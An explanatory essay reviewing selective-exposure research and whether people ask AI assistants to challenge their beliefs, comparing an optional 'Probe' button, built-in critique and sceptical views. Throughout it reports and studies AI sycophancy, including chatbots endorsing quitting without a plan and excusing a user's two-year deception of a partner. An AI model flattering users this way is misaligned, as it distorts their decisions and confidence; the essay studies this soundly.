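# Do people voluntarily ask AI to challenge their beliefs? The evidence from selective exposure and optional aids

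## What it means to seek disconfirming output from an AI

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot answer typed messages in ordinary language, and people use them to look things up and think through decisions. An assistant can usually argue for or against its user's view, but often argues against it only when asked. Whether people do ask is closely related to questions psychologists have studied since the 1950s, when Leon Festinger proposed that people who have committed to a view seek support for it to relieve the discomfort of inner conflict.

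A man who has half decided to leave his job, with no other lined up, might type, "Help me explain to my wife why quitting now is the right move." Questions about what to do in one's own life are common. They made up roughly 6% of a large sample of Claude conversations from March and April 2026, according to *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic. About a quarter of those were about work and careers. One of the study's examples of a bad answer is a model agreeing that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

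That answer is an example of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with, support or flatter the user more than is warranted. Anthropic's automated grader found it in 9% of the guidance conversations and in 25% of those about relationships. It was twice as common when the user had pushed back (18% versus 9%). These figures are approximate because the grader was a Claude model and staff checked only a small part of its work by hand.

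The man did not request disconfirming output, which is evidence or arguments against what he believes or is inclined to do. It might cover how long job searches take in his field, or how many months his savings would last. He can get such output in two ways. With critique on request, the assistant challenges him only when he asks it to, through a button, a mode or a prompt. With built-in challenge, the assistant raises objections without being asked. Microsoft's *Human-centered AI* (2025) announced both for Copilot. The assistant would sometimes push back on its own, and users could also choose a conversation style, "real talk", that challenges assumptions. Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026) reported that Microsoft had dropped the optional style by March 2026.

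A default is what happens if the user changes nothing. According to OpenAI's help pages, ChatGPT has a standard style called Default, and a user who wants another must choose it in the personalization settings. Friction is a step, delay or question that the user must get through before going on. *Fighting Frictionless Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, combines critique on request with friction. It proposes a "Probe" button that fetches the best opposing case, and suggests that on perhaps a quarter of presses the user should first have to guess what the alternatives are. Uptake is the share of users who use an optional feature like this, or the share of occasions on which they use it.

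Selective exposure means choosing what information to see based on what one already believes. It usually takes the form of a congeniality bias, choosing information that supports one's view more often than information that challenges it. Hart, Albarracín and colleagues (2009), in *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct*, describe the standard experiment. A participant reports an attitude or makes a decision, then chooses from a list of article titles or abstracts, half supporting that position and half contradicting it. The researcher counts the choices. A man leaning towards quitting who picked four articles in favour of it and one against would show the bias. Hart and colleagues attribute such choices to defense motivation (the wish to protect one's existing view) and accuracy motivation (the wish to be right), which can conflict.

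Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach. A central point of Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is that people cannot believe whatever they like. They try to build a justification that would convince a neutral observer, and they give up the desired conclusion if they cannot find the evidence for it. The bias lies in the search, because they recall the facts that help and do not notice that a different wish would have brought different facts to mind. A man who could think of two good reasons to quit can now get ten from a chatbot in a few seconds, so the limit Kunda described may constrain him less.

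### Preferring agreement, avoiding disagreement and never thinking to ask

Suppose the man never asks for the case against quitting. He may enjoy agreement and seek it out, he may dislike disagreement enough to avoid it, or it may never have occurred to him to ask. Discussions of echo chambers often fail to distinguish these explanations, although only the outward behaviour is the same.

Garrett (2009), in *Echo chambers online?*, distinguished seeking support for one's opinions from avoiding challenges to them. He recruited 727 readers of two partisan American news sites, one on the left and one on the right, showed each reader short descriptions of five news items, and recorded which items they wanted to read and how long they spent reading them. Readers were more likely to want a story when they expected it to support their opinion, and only marginally less likely to want it when they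 expected a challenge. Once they had opened a story, they spent longer on it if it contained views they disagreed with.

*Liberals and conservatives are similarly motivated to avoid exposure* reports that most people on both sides of the same-sex marriage debate gave up a chance to win money to avoid hearing from the other side. This conflicts less with Garrett's result than it seems to, because a news story usually mixes views, so a reader can find agreeable parts in it, whereas the people who turned down the money would have heard only the opposing side. A "challenge me" button also offers only disagreement, so Garrett's encouraging result may apply better to objections inside an ordinary answer than to objections behind a button.

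Evidence that people may never think to ask for opposing information comes from search engines. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and to write the search term they would use to find out. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis scored whether each term leaned towards risks or benefits. The terms tended to lean towards what people already believed (a correlation of 0.34), yet only 8% said they had meant to confirm their belief, and leaving those people out barely changed the result. In the other studies that asked about motives, between 5% and 11% said they were seeking confirmation. These shares are probably a lower bound, because people may not know or report their own motives. The correlations are also modest, and for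 six topics that the researchers chose, such as gas prices and nuclear energy, they ranged only from 0.13 to 0.24. Still, people can ask a slanted question without wanting to be told they are right.

The best way for an AI tool to present objections depends on why a user doesn't ask for them. Someone who merely prefers agreement will probably read an objection included in the AI's answer, even if they wouldn't have looked for one. Someone who avoids disagreement won't press a button that requests objections, and may also skim past one included in the answer. For someone who never thought of asking, a visible button might be enough, provided they see how it applies to their question.

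### How an AI could amplify motivated reasoning

People may not ask chatbots to challenge their beliefs, and talking with an agreeable chatbot may also strengthen the views they already lean toward. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) gives one account of how this strengthening could happen, in four steps.

The user frames the question, and the man who asks why quitting is right assumes that it is. This kind of framing can be an ordinary habit of inquiry that psychologists call a positive test strategy, in which people look for cases that would turn up if their idea were true. In Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle, participants had to find the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12 and get a yes. The real rule was "increasing numbers", so the yes was correct, but they learned almost nothing from it.

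Next, the model follows the question's frame. A language model produces text that fits what came before, so Du argues that a premise in the prompt tends to survive into the reply. Training on human ratings can add to this, since people often rate agreement highly. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reviews research finding that models defer more to an opinion in the first person ("I think the answer is X") than to the same opinion in the third person. Leung and Urminsky gave people ChatGPT's answers to questions that leaned one way or the other. The answers mentioned the opposing view, but readers still came away with different beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy, by about half a standard deviation (a Cohen's d of about 0.5). That study used GPT-3.5, and newer models may follow the frame less. In Anthropic's tests on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7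 was sycophantic half as often as the version before it.

The user then gains arguments and confidence. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Write $h$ for a hypothesis and $d_0$ for what the user knows at the start. The user tells the chatbot the hypothesis he favours, $h^*$. An unbiased source would reply with evidence drawn from how things really are. A sycophantic one replies with evidence $d_1$ drawn from $p(d \mid h^*)$, that is, the sort of evidence one would expect to see if $h^*$ were true. The user takes it for ordinary evidence and updates by Bayes' rule:

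$$p(h \mid d_0, d_1) \propto p(d_1 \mid h)\, p(h \mid d_0)$$

Averaged over the hypotheses these users might bring and the replies they might get, their belief in $h$ stays at its starting value, $p(h \mid d_0)$, so as a group they learn nothing. But each user keeps receiving evidence that fits his own starting guess and becomes surer of it.

Suppose the man thinks quitting has a 60% chance of working out, and the chatbot gives him three arguments for it. If he treats each argument as independent evidence that is twice as likely to turn up when the plan is sound as when it isn't, his confidence rises to 92%. But he has learned nothing new about the job market, because the chatbot picked the arguments to support quitting.

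This derivation holds even if the user doesn't want a particular answer. Motivated reasoning would add to the effect, since a user who hopes to quit has less reason to ask where the arguments came from. Knowing about sycophancy only partly protects the user. In the mathematical model from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), a user who suspects the chatbot of flattery can still drift into a false belief. That user notices extreme sycophancy and becomes sceptical, so a milder degree, close to what he expected, can do more harm.

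Finally, the man's next question is narrower. After reading ten reasons to quit, he asks how to word his resignation, and the earlier conversation is now part of the prompt. Du expects contrary information to become less likely with each exchange unless the user asks for it. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) reports this kind of loop in 300 simulations without human users, where paranoia in the user's messages increased paranoia in the chatbot's replies, and vice versa.

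All of this is still a hypothesis, as Du acknowledges. Evidence for single steps does not show that they form a loop when real people use a chatbot over many turns. A user may grow more confident and then ask a wider question, or leave the chat and talk to someone else. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also provides evidence against the pessimistic reading. The chatbot in its experiment was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it on average brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate where a correct answer existed. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened the convergence.

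### From noticing a critique to a better belief

If the loop is real, a critique feature could break it, but the user would have to notice the feature, use it, read the output and take it seriously. The criticism would then have to improve the user's belief or decision. If half of the remaining users dropped out at each of these five steps, about 3% would complete them all.

Research on selective exposure mainly covers the second link, use. It tells us little about noticing, because participants in the standard experiment are shown the opposing articles and asked to choose, while chatbot users have to find the option or think of it themselves. Studies that also recorded reading time, such as Garrett's, provide some evidence about reading.

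Seeking criticism is different from taking it seriously, which has its own literature. *A New Method for Re-Analyzing Evaluation Bias* distinguishes selective exposure from evaluation bias, which is overvaluing information that fits one's view and devaluing the rest. Garrett's readers may have spent longer on uncongenial stories because they were open-minded or because they were looking for flaws, and reading time can't show which. A similar problem arises in the Probe proposal, where some users might press the button to feel good about themselves and revise nothing. Timing may also matter. In experiments that Kunda reviews, telling people that they would have to justify their judgments reduced bias only if they heard it before they saw the information. If that carries over, a critique will have less effect on someone who has already read ten reasons to quit.

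The last link needs the most care, because the man may be right to quit. *Individual Mental Abilities vs. the World's Problems* treats further search as worth the effort only so far as it is likely to change one's mind in the correct direction, which is less likely when one's current option is already good. Searching can also mislead. In one study in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, people who searched online to check a news story became 7.2 percentage points more likely to rate true stories as true, but also 5.7 points more likely to rate false or misleading ones as true. Trying harder to be accurate doesn't always help. Kunda cites an experiment in which people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details. A chatbot told to object will always find some objection, and even a weak one could persuade the man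 to drop a sound plan.

Counting changed minds is therefore a poor way to evaluate a critique feature. Where a correct answer exists, researchers can check whether users moved towards it. They can seldom do this for a decision like the man's, so it may be more useful to ask whether his confidence came to match the strength of his case. He might read the objections and still quit, but save six months' rent first and be better off for it.

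## Three views on who should start the challenge

The man who wants to quit his job may never think of saving six months' rent unless prompted. Some people would give him an easy way to ask for objections and otherwise leave him alone. Others want the assistant to raise objections unasked. A third group doubts that it matters much who raises the objection, either because he would dismiss it or because an ordinary answer would already include it. Hardly anyone holds just one of these views, and the detailed proposals combine parts of each other.

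### Leave the challenge to the user

The Probe button from LessWrong is a concrete proposal of this kind. Its author began to think that something like a relationship was emerging in some chatbot sessions, but later concluded that sycophancy and the author's own prompting had caused that impression. The author then made a habit of asking the AI to raise questions, and felt better informed and better at finding arguments as a result. The button would offer the same kind of questioning to people who haven't formed that habit.

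It would be a faint button near the top of the screen that becomes more visible when the system detects opposing facts or plausible alternatives missing from its answer. Pressing it would start a more thorough search for contrary evidence, and the system would check the result for confirmation bias before showing it. Another suggestion is to attach sources and confidence scores, so that users can tell weak objections from strong ones. In the man's case, the button might brighten after the tenth reason to quit, and pressing it might bring up typical job-search times in his field, with a note on how reliable the figures are.

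The first argument for waiting until he presses it is autonomy. He asked for help explaining a decision to his wife, and he may have spent months reaching it. An assistant that replies by arguing about the decision puts its guess about what he needs ahead of what he said he needed. Yuan Sun and Ting Wang, the researchers featured in the University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?*, make the related recommendation that users should control how far an AI adapts to them.

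The next premise is that people take help better when they are ready for it. In *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening*, Harari and Amir (2025) asked 761 American workers to imagine preparing a client presentation. Some read that they had asked ChatGPT or a colleague for help, and others read that they had received an unrequested offer of help. Unrequested help threatened people's sense of competence and independence more than requested help did, and those who felt more threatened were less willing to accept the help or use the AI again. A second experiment, with 571 people, distinguished offering help from providing it without asking first. Both were more threatening than requested help, and the two did not differ significantly from each other.

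If unrequested help with slides can sting, an unrequested case against a life decision might sting more. This extrapolates from imagined scenarios about help, in which nobody was criticized. The second experiment also raises a problem for the Probe button, because a button that lights up is itself an unrequested offer. The button's author seems aware of this risk and asks readers whether people would find the label "Probe" unthreatening.

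The last premise is commercial. Most requests, such as those for a recipe or a tidier email, don't call for a debate. The author thinks a default "Challenge me" mode would be too annoying to be commercially viable, and that constantly searching for opposing facts would cost too much. If users can switch to a more agreeable competitor in a minute, a challenge that drives them away helps nobody. An optional mode may not last either, as the short life of Copilot's "real talk" style suggests.

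Research doesn't always favour waiting for the user to start an AI's help. *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) notes that preferences for automatic or manual control vary with the task and the person. It also describes a study in which a chatbot that took the initiative improved stress management more than one that waited for users to start, and satisfied them more.

The Probe proposal states that it isn't for people who actively avoid strain and dissonance. A defender can answer that no design does much for someone determined not to listen, and that a faint button barely bothers everyone else. The brightening is meant for people who would welcome an objection but never think to request one. Whether it helps them depends largely on whether the system can detect what its own answer omitted, which the author leaves open. A model that followed the user's framing closely enough to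 leave out the savings question may also fail to detect the omission. The author suggests a second, adversarial search as a possible solution, but doesn't know whether it is feasible.

### Build the challenge into the product

People who want the assistant to challenge users unasked argue that a button would miss users who don't notice that balance is lacking. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, reported by Stanford University (2026), participants could not tell when an AI was being overly agreeable. The chatbots rarely told users that they were "right" and tended to express approval in neutral, academic language. When one user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, the model's reply attributed this to a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money. Somebody who takes that for an impartial assessment has no reason to press a button marked "Probe".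 Trying the alternatives doesn't necessarily help either. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic chatbot over a neutral and a challenging one.

The argument also depends on discomfort having value. Anat Perry, a social psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, defends it in *In defense of social friction* (2026), a commentary that *Science* published alongside Cheng's study. Perry uses "friction" to mean the unpleasantness that can come with honest feedback from other people, which is broader than a delay or an extra step in an interface. "It doesn't make us feel good, this friction, but we learn from it," she told Scientific American in *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. She argues that people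 use such feedback to learn how to fit into their social world, and that distorted feedback from a flattering machine leaves them worse at dealing with others and mostly unaware of the danger. *Against Frictionless AI* extends the argument to work, saying that AI removes "desirable difficulties", the kind of effort that helps people grow.

Perry makes a strong argument against flattery, but it supports a chatbot that objects only if we also assume that an objection from software works like one from a person. The friction Perry defends comes from people. If the man's wife is frightened by his plan, her reaction tells him something about their marriage as well as his finances, and he can't dismiss it as easily as he can close a chat window. One could accept everything Perry says and conclude that the assistant should send the man to talk to his wife before helping him prepare a speech.

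Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, makes the fullest case for building challenge into products in *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024). Sarkar argues that as AI produces more of the text, code and images in office work, people spend more of their time deciding when to use it, how to frame the task and whether the result is any good. Much of this requires judgement beyond catching errors. In Sarkar's example, a history professor asks Bing's chatbot how to evaluate Thomas Jefferson's legacy and receives a summary of the general consensus, in which Jefferson championed democracy and also owned hundreds of slaves. A historian would want to know who constructed this account, from what sources, and how other accounts differ, but a curious reader without that training might not think to ask.

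Sarkar then argues that the usual idea of AI as an assistant rules out supplying those questions, because an assistant's job is to advance the task in the direction the user has set. Sarkar instead proposes AI as a "provocateur", which criticises a report rather than finishing it, looks for thin arguments and hidden assumptions, and may ask whether the work is worth doing at all. As evidence that software can do this, Sarkar cites work from the 1980s by Gavriel Salomon, in which a program that periodically showed students critical questions produced lasting gains in their reading comprehension. Such tools are rare outside education, and Sarkar thinks designers have a responsibility to change that.

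Sarkar concedes that "a constant barrage of criticism would frustrate users," which is also the Probe author's worry. Sarkar proposes relying less on chat and more on the layout of the tool. A word processor could help users map an argument and link each claim to its evidence. A spreadsheet could prompt people to write down the assumptions behind a projection. The answer about Jefferson might appear as a map of the evidence for and against its claims. Sarkar would also adapt the criticism to the context, but leaves open what kinds of provocations a tool should use, how many, and how often.

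With that concession, a provocateur that raises objections only when the stakes are high is not very different from a button that lights up when there is an objection to show. They still differ in what happens if the man does nothing. The Probe button leaves him with his ten reasons to quit, while a provocateur shows him at least one objection.

Supporters of built-in challenge also have an answer to the objection about autonomy. They argue that the ordinary reply isn't neutral, since it gives those ten reasons and leaves out the savings. If that selection doesn't violate his autonomy, one added sentence about rent probably doesn't either, as long as he can ignore it and still get the help he asked for. This argument weakens as the challenge becomes harder to skip, and it doesn't apply to an assistant that withholds the draft until he has defended his decision.

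Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on a small scale in *It makes you think*. They had 24 people draw up shortlists with an AI that suggested factors for ranking the candidates. In one condition, each suggestion came with a critique of at most two sentences that pointed out a risk, bias or limitation. The critiques could prompt people to think critically about both the suggestions and their own thinking. But the study was exploratory, and its critiques were aimed at the AI's suggestions, which are easier to hear criticized than one's own plans.

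The same study offers some guidance on when to interrupt. People's experience of the critiques depended on how urgent and important the task was, on their expertise and sense of responsibility, and on whether they could act on the criticism. For example, "Save six months' rent first" is easier to act on than "the job market is uncertain." Drosos and colleagues also describe earlier evidence on unrequested prompts as mixed and dependent on context. One investment tool interrupted only when the user was about to make an important decision, whereas a language-learning tool interrupted at random.

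According to *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations* (2026), users who knew a subject well sometimes found the AI's provocations condescending or redundant, particularly when it questioned assumptions they thought they already understood. Some users also wanted to work out their own ideas before consulting the AI.

Against this, Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* reports a survey in which AI users said they wanted more challenge and correction, and suggests that the obstacle may be how companies design chatbots more than what people want. But it is easy to ask for challenge in a survey, and the people who chose Ibrahim's sycophantic chatbot had just tried a challenging one. The survey also gives some support to letting users request challenge themselves, because people who want more of it ought to be willing to press a button for it.

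### Doubt that delivery is the main problem

Two arguments lead to this position, one pessimistic and one optimistic. The pessimistic one is that people discount disagreement however it reaches them. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 people read about a patient's symptoms, choose one of three diagnoses, and then hear an AI voice agree or disagree. Confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people bet on their own judgement and could adjust the bet after seeing a partner's. The strength of the partner's opinion influenced people only when the partner agreed with them. If people treat chatbots in the same way, a carefully argued objection will have little more effect than a weak one, and it hardly matters whether users request it with a button or receive it by default.

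However, the diagnosis experiment is poor support for such a strong conclusion. Participants changed their answer in 45.7% of the cases where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of the cases where it agreed. Their average confidence stayed flat, but that average combines people who changed their answer with people who didn't, so it can't show that they ignored the AI. But participants were guessing about a stranger's symptoms. Someone who has already told his friends that he is leaving has more reason not to change his mind.

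The optimistic argument is that ordinary chatbots already supply enough opposing material. That would help explain why even the sycophantic chatbot in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. If so, a critique feature could add only what the ordinary answer left out.

The best support for this position comes from a broader argument about how to judge chatbots. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, an essay from mid-2026, Tappin argues that the effect of using a chatbot depends on what the person would have done otherwise. Learning how chatbots affect people and society therefore requires comparing them with whatever they actually replace. Many studies make some other comparison, which can change how large the effect looks and whether it looks harmful or helpful.

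Tappin's main example is *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the study that prompted Perry's commentary. Participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. Those who got the sycophantic one came away more convinced they were right and less inclined to apologise. Tappin accepts the result but points out that it compares two AIs. In one experiment the non-sycophantic AI had instructions to regard the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, and few people with a grievance would otherwise have sought out an adviser like that. The study also found that chatbots affirmed users 49% more often than humans did, but this has a similar limit, because the humans were mostly strangers on Reddit and advice columnists, and a spouse or close friend might flatter as much as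 the chatbot or more.

Other research in the essay shows that how well chatbots do can depend on what they are compared with. People who looked into American crime rates and vaccine safety with ChatGPT ended up with more accurate views than people who did no research, and about as accurate as people who searched the web. Chatbots have had mixed results against material written by experts, and have sometimes done worse. Most of these studies used older versions of ChatGPT, and Tappin expects that newer models with built-in web search may do better.

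Tappin writes about chatbots in general and doesn't discuss critique features, but the argument applies to them too. Suppose the man would otherwise have asked his brother, who has loathed the employer for years. A mildly flattering chatbot that mentions savings late in its answer is then an improvement, even though he never pressed a button to request a critique. If he would otherwise have talked to his wife, the same chatbot may leave him worse off, and even a good critique might not make up for missing that conversation.

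This is a good reason to distrust studies that test a critical AI only against one built to flatter, but a weaker reason to think that delivery doesn't matter. For someone at an AI company choosing between a button and a built-in objection, the relevant comparison is between those two designs. The man's brother matters only if the choice of design affects whether the man consults the chatbot at all. If the chatbot is already better than the brother, an objection that is easy to add might improve it further.

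One part of Tappin's argument even favours building challenge in. Tappin notes that far fewer people may be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot for five or ten minutes than to watch a 30-second political advertisement, so the chatbot could have less effect overall even if it is more persuasive. Similarly, an excellent critique that people must click a button to see could do less good than a mediocre one that everybody sees.

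Tappin acknowledges that evidence about what chatbots replace is hard to collect. Browsing records miss what people do offline, and surveys depend on memory and stated intentions. The alternatives also change as chatbots spread, since the friends people would once have phoned may also be spending their time with chatbots.

### Four questions that divide them

Some of this disagreement is about values, and an experiment won't change the mind of someone who thinks an assistant should never volunteer an opinion on a user's life. But most of it is about four questions of fact.

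People may avoid disagreement, or they may merely like agreement. Strong avoidance would support the pessimistic argument, because neither a button for requesting a challenge nor a built-in objection would work.

The Probe proposal depends most on whether people use optional aids and which people use them. A button could attract a fair number of users and still achieve little if most of them already question themselves.

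Sarkar's proposal works only if unrequested challenge improves decisions more than an ordinary reply would, without provoking the defensiveness that Harari and Amir found. The diagnosis experiment can't show whether it does, because the researchers didn't designate any diagnosis as correct.

The last question is whether people keep using a product that challenges them, and the answer could matter more than the other three. In a made-up example, 1,000 users each arrive with a conclusion in mind. If 5% of them press a button for a critique, and it improves the decisions of 40% of those who do, the button produces 20 better decisions. A built-in objection that helps 5% of the people who see it produces 50, as long as everybody stays. But if 300 users leave for a more flattering assistant, the objection helps 35 of those who remain. If the flattery then leads 10% of those who left to make a worse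 decision, 30 people are harmed and the net gain falls to 5.

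## What experiments on selective exposure found

For almost seventy years, psychologists have studied whether people avoid disagreement, mostly by letting them choose between material for and against their views. In a 1961 experiment, J. S. Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more to a child's development, then let them choose between speeches on the two sides. The mothers overwhelmingly chose the speech that supported their own view.

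Hart and colleagues combined the results of many experiments like this one in a meta-analysis. For each result, they calculated d, a measure of how strongly people preferred material that supported their view over material that opposed it. A negative d means that they preferred the opposing material. Adams's two groups of mothers had d values of 0.71 and 0.55, which are strong preferences by the standards of this research.

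### The dispute over Festinger's prediction

Festinger had predicted this kind of choice in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance* (1957). Dissonance is the discomfort of inner conflict, and it should be worst after a commitment, because every good point of the rejected option then counts against the choice. Someone who has resigned from a job should therefore want articles on the benefits of leaving more than someone who is still deciding. A study of car owners from the same year fits this prediction, since owners of new cars preferred supportive information more strongly (d = 0.95) than owners of older cars did (d = 0.63).

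In 1965 Jonathan Freedman and David Sears reviewed 14 research reports and found little laboratory support for Festinger's prediction that people prefer information they agree with. When people were free to choose, the results contradicted the prediction about as often as they confirmed it. Freedman and Sears accepted that people mostly come across agreeable information in daily life, but thought that people's surroundings could explain this without any such preference. They also suspected that people chose information more for its usefulness than for whether they agreed with it.

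Their own experiments gave them reason to doubt Festinger. In one that used a trial, participants who favoured conviction strongly preferred new information supporting the other side (d = -1.00), while those who favoured acquittal had almost no preference (d = 0.06). In an experiment by Freedman that used an interview, both groups preferred opposing information even more strongly (d = -1.49 and -1.44). These are among the strongest preferences for opposing material in the literature.

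Two reviews in the mid-1980s, by John Cotton and Dieter Frey, were more favorable to Festinger. They covered 29 and 34 reports and concluded that the bias appears under certain conditions, such as when people feel committed to their view. Cotton and Frey also noted that people like new or useful information, so an experiment can miss the bias if the opposing articles offer more of it than the supporting ones.

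None of these reviews calculated how large the bias was. Hart and colleagues did, using 67 reports of 91 studies, which they divided into 300 groups with just under 8,000 participants. The average d was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.39), so people did, on average, prefer information that agreed with them, as Festinger had predicted. But the groups ranged from -1.50, among people who had just received support for their view, to 3.32, among smokers in a high-commitment condition, and chance can't explain so wide a spread. A reviewer with only a dozen or so experiments could easily have reached either conclusion, which helps explain why the dispute lasted so long.

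### What an average of 0.36 means

A d is hard to picture, but it converts into a share of choices. When an experiment reported how many people chose each side, Hart and colleagues took the logarithm of the odds and divided it by 1.81 to get d. Multiplying by 1.81 reverses the step:

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = 1.81 \times 0.36 \approx 0.65, \qquad \text{odds} = e^{0.65} \approx 1.92$$

People made about 1.92 supporting choices for each opposing one, so about 34% of their choices, or $1/(1 + 1.92)$, were opposing. If people picked without bias between an article that agreed with them and one that didn't, that share would be 50%.

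This assumes that each person chooses once, between one supporting and one opposing article that are otherwise equally attractive. If people can take several articles, 1.92 is the ratio of the odds of taking a supporting article to the odds of taking an opposing one, and the result looks milder. Someone who takes 60% of the supporting articles would take about 44% of the opposing ones. The conversion also assumes that people's preferences roughly follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, which is the source of the 1.81 figure. Finally, it treats an average over very different experiments as if it described a typical one.

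One in three is also not a forecast of how many people would press a critique button, which they would first have to notice.

The table lists the conditions that Hart and colleagues examined, with the share of opposing choices that each d implies under the same assumptions.

| Condition | d | Opposing choices implied |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the person's values: strong / weak | 0.51 / 0.24 | 28% / 39% |
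| Closed-mindedness: high / low | 0.69 / 0.11 | 22% / 45% |
| Commitment to the view: high / moderate / low (only studies that compared levels) | 0.43 / 0.24 / 0.15 | 31% / 39% / 43% |
| Confidence in the view: high / moderate / low | 0.23 / 0.37 / 0.45 | 40% / 34% / 31% |
| Before choosing, the view met with: support / neither / challenge | 0.16 / 0.38 / 0.27 | 43% / 33% / 38% |
| Quality of supporting material: high / moderate / low | 0.41 / 0.37 / 0.00 | 32% / 34% / 50% |
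| Quality of opposing material: high / moderate / low | 0.40 / 0.37 / 0.01 | 33% / 34% / 50% |
| Chance to change the decision: yes / no | 0.37 / 0.36 | 34% / 34% |
| Personal consequences: yes / no | 0.39 / 0.35 | 33% / 35% |
| Usefulness of supporting material: high / no task / low | 0.36 / 0.39 / -0.16 | 34% / 33% / 57% |
| Usefulness of opposing material: high / no task / low | 0.31 / 0.39 / 0.51 | 36% / 33% / 28% |
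| More useful side: supporting / neither / opposing | 0.54 / 0.38 / -0.39 | 27% / 33% / 67% |
| Topic: religion and values / politics / health and self / buying and games / business | 0.48 / 0.46 / 0.36 / 0.27 / 0.20 | 30% / 30% / 34% / 38% / 41% |

Whether an issue had personal consequences made almost no difference to how strongly people preferred information that agreed with them, but the preference was roughly twice as strong when the issue was tied to their values. The man who wants to quit his job has a lot at stake, but that alone may not make him curious about objections, and he may be even less curious if he sees quitting as a matter of self-respect.

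People who were confident in their view were more willing to look at the other side, but people who had committed themselves to a view, for instance by defending it to an audience, were less willing. The confident people presumably expected to cope with what they found. Someone who has told all his friends that he is leaving but privately has doubts is highly committed and not very confident, so the table suggests that he would avoid objections more than most.

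Dissonance theory also predicts that challenging people's beliefs makes them look for support. On average it didn't, but people who had just received support were less biased afterwards. This could help chatbot designers, since a user who has read ten reasons to quit might then feel secure enough to read two against. But the finding is weak, because it rests on 19 groups and the difference was not significant in the studies that directly compared people who had and hadn't received support.

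Together, the conditions related to defense motivation explained 13% of the variation between groups, and those related to accuracy motivation explained another 7%, leaving most of the variation unexplained.

### When people prefer the other side

In 1964 Lance Canon led some participants to expect a debate and others to expect only to state their own opinion. Confident participants who expected a debate preferred opposing material (d = -0.55, or roughly 73% of choices). Unconfident participants who expected only to state their opinion preferred supporting material (d = 1.14), which implies that about 11% of their choices were opposing material. Confident participants who expected only to state their opinion and unconfident participants who expected a debate both mildly preferred supporting material (d = 0.32 and 0.23, respectively).

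Freedman ran a similar experiment a year later. People who expected a debate again preferred opposing material, though less strongly, and this time confidence made no difference (-0.27 for confident people and -0.29 for the others). People without a task had practically no preference (0.04). In 1973 Hillis and Crano had people prepare to argue for one side of the abortion debate. Pro-choice participants who had to make the pro-life case mostly preferred pro-life material (-1.26). Among pro-life participants who had to make the pro-choice case, those with strong views preferred pro-choice material (-0.51), and the rest had no preference.

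These experiments supply most of the evidence for the table's figure of -0.39, which means that, on average, people preferred opposing material when it was more useful. That average covers only 11 groups from five reports, and four of the groups come from the abortion experiment. In three of the 11 groups, people still leaned towards their own side. One of those three, in a 1967 study by Clarke and James, expected a debate but preferred supporting material by 0.47.

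Supporting material makes people feel right, but someone who has read nothing else is badly prepared for a debate. A debater needs to know the objections, even those that would otherwise be unwelcome. The man who wants to quit is in a similar position, because his wife will have questions. He might ignore a button labelled "Challenge my decision" but gladly press one labelled "What is she likely to ask?", although both could raise the same concern about six months' rent.

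But reading opposing material to rebut it need not open anyone's mind, because a debater looks for weak points and can stop once he has an answer. A 1969 experiment by Aaron Lowin suggests that some people who choose opposing material are looking for arguments that are easy to refute. Confident participants preferred opposing articles when novices wrote them (-0.50) and supporting articles when experts wrote them (0.52). Less confident participants showed the same pattern (-0.18 and 0.64). Negative values mean a preference for opposing articles. Similarly, some users may like an AI's critique button because its critiques are weak.

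People can search for information in a balanced way and still judge it one-sidedly. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* reports three studies in which people's preferences had no effect on what information they selected. The participants said they had aimed for a mix of positive and negative points. Yet they evaluated what they found in favour of the option they already preferred, both before and after choosing. The classic experiments can't show whether Canon's debaters did something similar.

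Preparing a rebuttal can still do some good, because people who collect objections in order to answer them may find one they can't answer.

The number of options can also reverse the bias. In studies that Peter Fischer and others published in 2008, some participants chose from two pieces of information and others from ten. With two pieces, participants leaned towards the opposing one in six of seven comparisons, usually with a d between -0.3 and -0.45. With ten, they leaned towards supporting material in five of the seven. Hart and colleagues suggest that a long list may tire people into using a shortcut, such as assuming that opposing information is unreliable, or may bring their own view more strongly to mind. A single critique button beside an ordinary answer is closer to a choice between two pieces than among ten, which is mildly encouraging. But most of Fischer's topics had little to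 do with people's values.

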